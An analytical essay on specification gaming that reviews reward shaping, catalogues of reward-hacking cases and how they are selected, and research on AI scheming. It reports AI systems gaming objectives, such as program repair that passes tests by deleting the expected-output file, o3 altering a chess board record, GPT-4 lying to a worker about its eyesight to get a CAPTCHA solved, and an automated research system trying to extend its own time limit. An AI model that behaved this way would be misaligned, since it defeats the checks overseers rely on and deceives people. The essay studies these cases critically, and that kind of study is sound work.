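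An example with invented numbers shows how a loop can earn more reward than reaching the goal. A boat must pass through ten sections of a course and earns 100 for finishing. To help it learn, the designer adds a bonus of 5 for each move into the next section, with no penalty for moving back. As is usual in reinforcement learning, later rewards count for less, with each move of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor, γ, of 0.99.

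Finishing in ten moves is worth about 139 at the start (91 from the prize and 48 from the bonuses). A boat that moves forward and back forever earns 5 on every second move, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.99²), or about 251, so the best policy is never to finish. If the bonus were 2 instead of 5, the best policy would be to finish, and the designer might never notice the loop in the reward.

### A bonus that removes the loop

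Adding bonuses to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses of the wrong form and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a rough measure of how promising that state is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state, s′, is

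F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Adding such bonuses leaves the best policies unchanged.

In the boat example, suppose the potential is −5 for each section still to go, so that it rises from −50 at the start to 0 at the finish. The first move forward gives a bonus of 0.99 × (−45) + 50, or 5.45. Moving back gives 0.99 × (−50) + 45, or −4.5. The discounted bonuses add up to 50 whether the boat goes back and forth forever or straight to the finish. The potential that the boat gains on entering a section cancels out when it leaves, so only the starting potential affects the total.

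| Reward | Finish in ten moves | Go back and forth forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 for finishing | 91 | 0 |
| The same, plus 5 for each move forward | 139 | 251 |
| The same, plus the potential-based bonus | 141 | 50 |

Klassen sets out the general proof, which uses the same cancellation. The bonuses change the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms the bonuses have the same effect on learning as using the potentials to set the agent's initial estimates, so they can give the agent a head start without changing the goal.

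This also means potential-based bonuses can't correct a wrong goal. Suppose the 5 points for each forward move were part of the game's own score, and the designer had chosen that score as the objective. A potential-based bonus would add 50 to both totals, and the loop would still score higher, 301 to 189. The *CoastRunners* team had this problem, because the points for targets were the objective. The method suits the bicycle much better, because the reward for progress was meant only to help the agent reach the goal. With a potential-based bonus, the agent would have lost on the way back what it gained on the way out.

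### Measuring one height or distance

Designers of simulated bodies often reward a quantity that the simulator can calculate easily, such as speed or height. Karl Sims scored his creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he had to let each creature settle before he began to reward movement, to stop creatures from raising their scores by toppling over.

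Peter Krčah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some that were just tall, motionless towers. He then scored creatures by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

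Krčah's first repair replaced one inadequate measurement with another. David Ha's walker, which could alter its own body, grew extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward. None of these results depended on an error in the simulated physics. But the cases aren't completely separate, since Krčah was building on Sims's work and all three designers gave their creatures a movement task.

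Current benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy with it and then revises the reward. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the study's authors judged all nine unnatural. In a second test that did not depend on those judgments, the researchers hand-programmed one policy to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

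### Making it cheap to stop playing

PlayFun, Tom Murphy's program for Nintendo games, paused *Tetris* indefinitely to avoid losing. An ordinary game of *Tetris* continues until the player loses. If losing lowers an agent's reward and pausing does not, an agent about to lose can do no better than pause.

In a 2008 project, Salge and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to breed programs for a strategy game. The algorithm was more likely to eliminate programs that lost, so crashing the game became an advantage, and several programs evolved ways to do it.

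A program can also win by crashing its opponent. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an unlimited board. One program had evolved to request a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include that location, ran out of memory and forfeited.

The earlier count classed *Tetris* as a poor score and the two crashes as software bugs. But all three programs benefited from rules that made an abnormal ending better than a loss.

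### Rewarding novelty

The fourth habit accounts for no row in the stored copy of the master list, but Dharna and colleagues include a clear case. In *Pokémon Red*, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a major reward, such as a badge for defeating a gym leader. Whidden therefore rewarded an agent whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had already seen.

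Rewarding new screens got the agent out of its starting room quickly. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for novelty.

An agent rewarded for novelty can still fall into a loop by looking at something that keeps changing, because each change brings another reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* adapts the potential-based method to exploration rewards of this general kind, to stop them from changing the best policy.

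### How practitioners write rewards

The catalogues show rewards that failed in memorable ways, so researchers also have to look at ordinary rewards to find out how common the habits are. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers about teaching programs to drive. They were confident that 13 used shaping, and thought that another two arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

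Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail, and eight of these used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it might change the best policy.

They also compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher total. Under the other two, a car with a high risk of crashing could still score higher than a parked one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reward function gives 100 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. A car that crashes on half its trips would then average the same total as a parked one. To move the break-even point to one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million.

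Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Despite these flaws, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that the designers had probably removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had started with a weighted sum of several terms, then adjusted it until the car drove satisfactorily. So a faulty habit can be very common in a field that contributes few cases to a catalogue.

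Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people design a reward for a small task. Food and water were in different corners of a grid, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The aim was to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

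A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have been enough, because every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added shaping. The best policy did the task properly under 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had failed to express the task.

Most participants made the mistake that produces loops. In interviews and comments, 83% described ranking the four states from best to worst, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the agent's best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, collecting a small reward indefinitely as the boat in the lagoon did.

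Testing a reward by trial and error may not reveal such problems. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions with different settings of one learning algorithm and, for each setting, ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. The correlations between these rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A reward that works well in one test may therefore do badly when the settings change.

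The participants were 29 students and one postdoctoral researcher, who had an hour for a single artificial task, so experienced engineers might do better. The two studies also aren't independent, because Knox, Allievi and Peter Stone worked on both and had already criticised trial-and-error design in the driving study. Still, their evidence is quite different, and the arithmetic on published driving rewards doesn't depend on how participants behaved in an experiment.

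### Custom or necessity?

On one reading, these habits are a local custom that better training could correct. Booth and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for this, because nearly everyone shaped a reward that needed no shaping. Training may also give reward design too little attention. Knox and colleagues found that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning spends only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure is available. Potential-based shaping has been available since 1999, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robotics projects have used simpler bonuses without its guarantee. Better tools might help too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's preferences match a person's, though it can be misleading if the person states their preferences inaccurately.

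Designers may instead keep using imperfect stand-ins because their true objectives give an agent too little to learn from. Agents complete NetHack so rarely that a reward for completion alone provides no usable signal. A driving agent rewarded only for arriving gets no feedback until the end of the trip. If the crash penalty is realistic, an agent that still drives badly may also learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves, which would be a form of temporary shaping.

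Potential-based shaping does not remove this difficulty. The ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved most of the task. In a test on a simulated running humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the method made learning only marginally faster, though its bonuses were easier to tune.

Replacing the human designer with a language model may not separate the two explanations, because language models learn from text and code that people wrote and could have picked up the same habits. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the models also wrote mostly weighted sums, and their later revisions mainly adjusted the weights, much as the driving researchers had done by hand. One resulting policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with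 more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different cases. Designers need stand-ins because objectives are sparse, and custom explains why they so often choose ones with familiar and avoidable mistakes. The difference affects how much the cases count as evidence. Similar failures produced by a custom share a source, so each adds little to the others. If hard tasks force designers to use imperfect stand-ins, similar failures are what the general claim predicts.

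The bicycle and soccer robot cases seem to result mostly from common habits of reward design, since a known change to the form of the bonus would have removed the incentive to loop. NetHack is better evidence for the general claim, because nobody could simply have switched to the true objective. *CoastRunners* falls between these cases. The team used the game's score because it assumed the score would reflect success in the race, not because an attempt to reward finishing had failed.

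## How do laboratories and list-makers decide which cases are recorded?

A case of specification gaming reaches a catalogue only if someone notices it, thinks it worth reporting and makes it public, and a list-maker accepts it. Each step favours some cases over others, and this selection effect makes the listed cases systematically different from all the cases that happened.

Recording a case can take years. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues published PAIRED, a training method in which one program sets tasks for two agents, one of which is its partner. The task-setter earns more reward the further its partner outscores the other agent, so it should favor difficult but possible tasks. In a robotics experiment, the task-setter could change the robot's joint resistance. It apparently learned to tell the two agents apart, because it made the task easier for its partner and much harder for the other.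 The researchers never fully established how it did this. The details became public only in August 2026, when Dharna and colleagues included them in their collection.

### Noticing, telling and publishing

Gaming is easy to miss because it produces high scores, just as success does. In the StarCraft project, the rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing. The agents were running out of the area where the training software controlled them, and control then passed to the game's built-in AI, which was quite good at fighting. Dharna and colleagues also describe a NetHack agent that seemed to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. It was staying on the first level and eating a hallucinogenic mould until a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle.

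Sometimes only an expert can recognise specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues recount that Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, and the experimenters were delighted until a specialist told them that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept such layouts. Anyone can see when a simulated creature falls over instead of walking, which may be one reason why the catalogues contain so many simulated bodies and video games.

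People who notice gaming often don't write it up. Lehman and colleagues suggest that this is because surprise is subjective, the exploit usually has nothing to do with the research question, and papers conventionally report only the final successful experiments. Researchers instead fix the bug, rerun the experiment and tell the story at conferences. They may also misjudge what they have found. A master's student named Frénoy noticed that some simulated organisms kept a gene that reduced their fitness and that they should have lost, but he dismissed this as an uninteresting quirk of the software. At a lab meeting, his colleagues recognised a genetic arrangement that also exists in nature. This was a discovery rather than a case of gaming, but it might have gone unrecorded if they had not recognised it.

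Laboratories also have their own reasons to publish a case or not. OpenAI described its racing boat in a post that also promoted its AI safety research and Universe, its new software for training agents. Another OpenAI team accidentally trained a text generator to be so positive that it turned every story it was tested on into a wedding party. According to Dharna and colleagues, this case first appeared in a 2022 blog post, and Paul Christiano, whose team had trained the model, added an explanation in a comment.

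Small preferences at each step can have a large combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of gaming each happen 1,600 times. One kind looks funny on video and has a 50% chance of getting through each of the four steps. The other shows up only in a table of figures and has a 25% chance at each step. About 100 cases of the first kind would reach the list, but only about 6 of the second. The two kinds are equally common, so a fair sample would have a diversity index of 2, while the list's index would be about 1.1.

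Krakovna's master list has no rows for honest solutions or for failed searches for loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models on nine games. The list has a row for each of the three games in which the agents' true scores collapsed and none for the other six, so a reader who had only the list could not work out that scores collapsed in three games out of nine.

The lists also undercount gaming. Dharna and colleagues count six of the 12 anecdotes in their chapter on reward hacking as newly documented, and there must be many more that nobody has sent in. So both the number of gaming cases and the number of occasions for gaming are unknown.

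### What each compiler was looking for

Lehman and colleagues sent their appeal to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, then chose about a third of the submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers behind each chosen submission became co-authors of the paper, which gave people a reason to send in a good story. The organisers also wanted to show that digital evolution, which biologists often dismissed as only a simulation, was as creative and surprising as natural evolution.

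They proposed surveying practitioners as a better way to find out how common surprises are. A survey would still rely on people's own reports, but it could include researchers who had no surprises to report.

Krakovna merged lists from Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and also drew on the 2018 collection. She screened these cases and those submitted by readers, and shortened or clarified some descriptions. When her list had about 50 cases, she estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it. That is about 12 minutes per case, enough to read a description and follow a link but not to investigate what happened.

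Some of her screening decisions were close. The two groups of anecdotes about gaming in the 2018 collection describe about 20 separate behaviours, and 16 of them have rows in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the copy of the master list stored in 2024. The other four are Schoenauer's rock layouts, a program that slept forever to save processor time, an optical design with a lens more than 20 metres thick, and a simulated robot arm whose main motor had accidentally been left disabled. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round so that the whole robot turned. The list includes a very similar case, in which an arm with a deliberately disabled gripper hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. The copy contains no explanation of why only one of these two cases has a row.

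Dharna and colleagues posted their appeal on social media and sent it to their contacts. They asked for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and linked to a sample anecdote to show the length, detail and "surprise factor" they wanted. They also wrote directly to researchers who had already told them such stories, for example over drinks at a conference. They credited contributors by name but did not make them co-authors, because co-authorship had caused problems in 2018.

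They also mostly left out experiments staged to see whether a model would deceive or threaten people, and focused on surprises that arose while researchers were studying something else. This makes the collection better evidence about ordinary research, because researchers who set out to provoke bad behaviour have more control over whether it appears.

Selection can also make a list look more varied than the events behind it. Compilers want new stories and tend to leave out near-duplicates, which raises the diversity index, but their shared taste for funny and visible failures lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so the indexes calculated earlier can't be used as estimates for anything beyond the master list.

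### The same stories in different catalogues

Six of the 12 anecdotes in Dharna and colleagues' chapter on reward hacking also have rows in the stored copy of the master list:

- the *CoastRunners* boat
- the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object
- the hide-and-seek agents
- CycleGAN, an image translator that hid the details of aerial photographs inside the maps it made from them
- an agent that learned to play the game *Doom* inside a neural network's imitation of it, and found movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming
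- an evolved circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal but picked up radio waves from nearby computers

Five of the six come from the public record. The collection counts the sixth, CycleGAN, as new, even though the behaviour was the subject of a 2017 paper and the master list already had a row for it. So "new" in this collection doesn't always mean previously unreported.

The 62 rows of the stored copy, the 20 or so gaming behaviours in the 2018 collection and the 12 anecdotes in the 2026 chapter add up to about 94 cases, but only about 72 of them are distinct. This count leaves out further exploits that the 2026 collection describes in its chapters on language models and science.

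The compilers overlap as well, since three of the six people who wrote the 2026 collection had worked on the earlier catalogues. The compilers also ran some of the recorded experiments themselves. Clune has three projects on the master list, and he also worked with Cong Lu, another of the 2026 compilers, on The AI Scientist, an automated research system that tried to extend its own time limit. This isn't improper, and the compilers know those experiments better than anyone, but a case is much more likely to be recorded if a compiler was there when it happened. And because the catalogues share compilers, a case that appears in two of them has not been confirmed twice.

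### Following a story back to its source

Dharna and colleagues call *CoastRunners* an Atari game and list it among the ALE games. OpenAI wrote in its original post that it was using Universe, and did not mention the ALE. The collection also changes a few words in a passage it presents as a direct quotation, so that "the score the player earned" becomes "the score the agent earned".

These mistakes don't change what the boat did, but the first affects any count of shared sources because it moves a case from a separate platform into the largest group. Someone who relied on the 2026 account would count 12 ALE cases on the master list instead of 11. Such an error can also spread, since later writers are likely to cite the newest and most formal account.

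At least ten rows of the master list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, have informal original sources: three YouTube videos, a tweet, a forum comment, a bug report, a set of slides, a game developer's blog, a project page and a news story. Some are good evidence. For example, a video of a walking figure sliding along with its legs hooked together shows the behaviour more directly than most papers could.

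The tweet and the forum comment are weaker sources because readers can't check them, though both stories may well be true. The Roomba row consists of what the robot's owner wrote on Twitter, and the list credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on. Another row describes an image classifier that got the right answers from where the pictures were stored on a hard drive. Its source is a Hacker News comment under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees.

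The tale of the neural network and the tanks shows how a story can change when people repeat it without a source. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares versions that disagree about what the network had learned and what it was meant to do. In some it had learned the weather or the time of day, while in others it relied on differences in how two rolls of film had been developed, or on the trees around the tanks. Its task in some versions was to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Branwen and several other people searched for more than five years without finding a primary source.

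The same essay describes another story that changed when it was retold. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the flaw. An article published the following year presented it as an ordinary network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

People retell a good story whether or not it is true, so twenty versions of the tank story are barely better evidence than one. The stored copy of the master list has no row for the tank story.

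Two of the catalogues check their cases more closely than the master list, which relies on links to sources. Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as a fact-checked collection of first-hand accounts, and the scientists who did the experiments helped to write it. Dharna and colleagues questioned some of the researchers, marked their words as quotations and promised contributors a chance to read the text before publication. These practices guard well against the kind of drift in retelling that produced the tank story.

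Checking protects less against faulty memory, because the person checking the account is often the person who supplied it. The 2018 collection is the original source for two rows of the master list: the carbon atoms in one place and the tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents. The tic-tac-toe competition took place in 1997, so that account appeared in print 21 years later.

### Anecdotes in research on AI scheming

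*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) raises similar worries about a neighbouring field, which studies whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape researchers watched their animals and recorded the most impressive things they did. A chimpanzee named Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and after he published his results the field lost its funding.

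Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theory and exaggerates its findings. They add that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a constant risk of bias and groupthink. They don't count the authors or show that bias produced any particular result. They also don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems.

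Summerfield and colleagues are also writing about a different behaviour, scheming, which involves concealment, and there was none in the case of the boat in the lagoon. They cite the large literature on specification gaming, including the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues, as one reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously, so it would be a mistake to quote their paper as an attack on the gaming catalogues.

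Still, the two subjects sometimes overlap, for example in a study of language models that cheated at chess by altering the record of the board. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to do this in 74% of games, but they object that the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected and may just have been bad. Krakovna guards against the same mistake by requiring that a case be a clear hack.

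Another case is GPT-4 getting a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Dharna and colleagues include it as an exception to their rule about staged tests. Like Summerfield and colleagues, they point out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and operated the website for the model, but they write that the model itself chose to lie. Summerfield and colleagues seem right to be more cautious about this, since, as they note, the prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the model received.

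Defenders of anecdotes can reply that one sound case shows that something can happen. Reporting that a system broke a rule doesn't require a control group. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single incident may be a fluke, like a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out once, and that only repetition reveals a tendency. Many gaming cases do recur. The treasure-room bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, turned up in 51 of 57 successful runs. Gaming also requires less interpretation than an ape's signs or a model's supposed intentions, because the score and the behaviour are both recorded.

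The worry about close-knit authorship applies more to the list-makers than to the experimenters. Karl Sims and Robert Feldt were not trying to prove anything about AI safety in the 1990s, and the exploits were obstacles for them. The compilers of 2018 and 2026 did have points to make, and surprising stories helped them do so. One group was mainly defending the creativity of digital evolution, while the other was mainly warning about unsafe AI.

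Terrace's remedy would also work for specification gaming. A laboratory could pick training runs at random, inspect what the agents did in each, and publish how many involved gaming and how many did not. The count would include ordinary runs, which no one has reason to send to a list-maker.

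## Does gaming appear where the tools and the people were different?

Gaming appears in cases that involved no physics engine, Atari game or reward written at OpenAI or DeepMind. Examples from the master list include an evolved electronic circuit, a program that repairs other programs, a designer of war-game fleets, a population of self-copying programs and an image translator. These cases still have some things in common with the others, usually how somebody measured success or who passed the story on.

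### A circuit that became a radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a resistor and a capacitor, a component that stores charge, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second.

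The experiment used real hardware, a board of programmable switches that Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, had introduced as a test platform. A genetic algorithm proposed settings for the switches. A computer applied each proposal to the board, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 readings over the next 2 milliseconds. At 25 kHz, that is enough time for only 50 cycles. The fitness score was

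score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the 20 readings, and k is a constant. The second part rewards a steady frequency close to the target. The first part rewards any output at all, including noise. Layzell added it because his preliminary experiments, which rewarded only real oscillation, had failed. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the algorithm had nothing to improve on.

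Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial. The waves stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

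Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings and stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers simulated their successful circuits in software, the simulated versions did not oscillate. A badly written simulator can't explain the radio, because the circuits evolved without one.

The case also depends little on people who collect stories about AI safety. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reported it, based on an interview with Layzell, 14 years before the first of the main catalogues. Bird and Layzell were pleased with the result and presented it as a rare example of a device that had built its own new sensor.

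But in both the radio and Lego arm projects, the designers rewarded partial progress to get learning started. Bird and Layzell say that evolution exploited a fitness function that rewarded amplifiers even when the output was noise. The earlier count put the radio under physical hardware, but it would fit just as well under poor scores.

Bird and Layzell's case isn't independent of the list's other hardware case either. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved at the same school of the University of Sussex. The circuit could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, and its timing seemed to depend on stray electrical properties of the chip. Bird and Layzell cite that result as a reason to think an oscillator without capacitors was possible, so their case was partly a consequence of Thompson's.

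### Passing the test without doing the task

GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes random changes to the software, runs each version on a set of tests, and breeds from the versions that pass the most. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, gives several examples of what can go wrong. In one, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program output an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order.

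In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. One version of the program deleted the file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues report that, with the file missing, every other version in the population suddenly got a perfect score too, even though the programs were still broken.

In a third example, a web server had a security hole in the feature that accepts data from visitors. GenProg had only five tests of the server's normal behaviour, and it closed the hole by removing the feature. With a sixth test, it found a good repair. Weimer blamed weak tests for such results, and advised programmers to ask whether an empty program, or one that always crashes, could pass the tests.

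Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who created GenProg, later generalized the point in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They observe that tests specify only part of what a program should do, so some program will always pass them without doing the rest. Researchers in program repair call this overfitting, and it became a major topic in their field. Their work is useful evidence because they found the problem in ordinary software, gave it a different name and studied it for their own reasons. But removing a feature isn't always a bad repair. In one trial with recorded web traffic, a GenProg patch disabled a minor function, and the effect on visitors' requests was too small to detect.

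The digital organisms that "played dead" exploited a test in a different way. Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. They had no fitness function; those that copied themselves faster left more descendants. Ofria wanted to know how they withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that was faster than its parent.

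The rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms evolved to perform them only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

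GenProg and Ofria's organisms came from separate research groups and involved different software. But both sets of cases reached the master list through the 2018 collection, which Ofria, Weimer and GenProg's co-creator Stephanie Forrest all helped write. The cases also share a source of failure, because each designer relied on a test that was easier to satisfy than the real requirement.

### Eurisko and CycleGAN

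Douglas Lenat's Eurisko is the oldest system on the master list. In the early 1980s it designed fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on ships. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, Eurisko won the competition two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by buying a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships.

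Eurisko shares no software with the later cases, but it isn't clear that the fleets are specification gaming. Lenat presumably wanted to win within the rules, and he did. Any intentions the fleets defeated were those of the people who wrote the rules. The program's other row is a better example, because Eurisko earned points by falsely naming itself as the author of valuable items. Both rows link to the same 1984 article, so they share a source as well as a program.

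CycleGAN had no reward, no game and no simulated world. Its neural networks were trained to turn an aerial photograph into a map, then turn the map back into a photograph that matched the original. Another network checked that the maps looked real. Dharna and colleagues describe a photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph because the network had encoded them in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see.

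The CycleGAN case shows that gaming doesn't require reinforcement learning or evolution. But an ordinary map doesn't record the dots on a roof, so no honest solution could have fully met the objective. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens when designers set an impossible objective than about whether optimization favors loopholes over honest solutions.

On Schupbach's account of varied evidence, these cases are valuable because they rule out rival explanations that another walking-robot case would not. The radio did not depend on simulated physics, GenProg worked on ordinary software, Ofria's organisms had no fitness function, and CycleGAN was not an agent.

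### One environment, many optimizers

The five systems differ from the main clusters in too many ways to show which difference matters. To find out whether gaming depends on the algorithm, researchers need to change only the algorithm and keep the same environment and score.

Suppose researchers train five algorithms in each of five environments and record the 25 results in a grid. If all five algorithms game one environment and none of the others, that environment has a flaw that any competent optimizer will find. If one algorithm games every environment and the other four game none, the algorithm is probably to blame. Gaming across most of the grid would support the general claim. A catalogue contains only a few cells from a much larger grid and omits those where no gaming occurred.

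The 2021 NetHack competition comes closest to filling one row of such a grid, because many agents played the same game. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters. This is good evidence that no single agent's design was responsible, but it covers only one game and one way of scoring it. The *Q\*bert* study also compared two algorithms on the same game, but three networks per method are too few to tell whether the choice of algorithm affected the discovery of the million-point bug.

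### Two robots that moved without their feet

Dharna and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from two simulated robots. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to build a library of gaits in simulation. The algorithm sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, with five levels from 0% to 100%, and looked for the fastest gait for each combination of levels. There were 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations, and the finished library contained about 13,000 gaits.

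The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The second robot was a humanoid. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, also searched for fast gaits at every combination of foot contact. A trial normally ended if the humanoid's torso dropped too low. The team later told Dharna and colleagues that when they removed this rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

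Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance as evidence that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms "routinely discover similar exploits", but the two algorithms were not very different. Batra and colleagues combined a standard reinforcement learning method with a search method descended from MAP-Elites, and used an evolution strategy to decide where to search next.

The tasks were even more similar. Both projects rewarded a simulated body for moving fast and sorted its gaits by foot contact. Batra and colleagues measured foot contact as in QDax, a software library that Antoine Cully of the six-legged project had co-written. The bodies, physics engines and research teams were different, so the agreement is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated algorithms on unrelated tasks would be.

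It is also doubtful that either robot was gaming anything. Both algorithms searched for a fast gait at every level of foot contact, including zero, so they had been set to find a gait that didn't use the feet, among others. Lehman and colleagues list the six-legged robot among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues say the humanoid exploited bugs in the physics engine, but they don't identify one.

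Jeff Clune, who worked on both the 2018 and 2026 collections, also co-wrote the study of the six-legged robot. His involvement helps explain why the compilers chose to compare these two robots, but it is no reason to doubt what either robot did.

### A designed experiment

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, set out to study gaming. They chose four simulated tasks, defined a true reward for each, and constructed nine flawed proxy rewards. They trained agents on the proxies and measured the agents' performance by the true rewards. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured traffic on only part of the road.

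| Task | Proxy rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling self-driving cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Playing the Atari game *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
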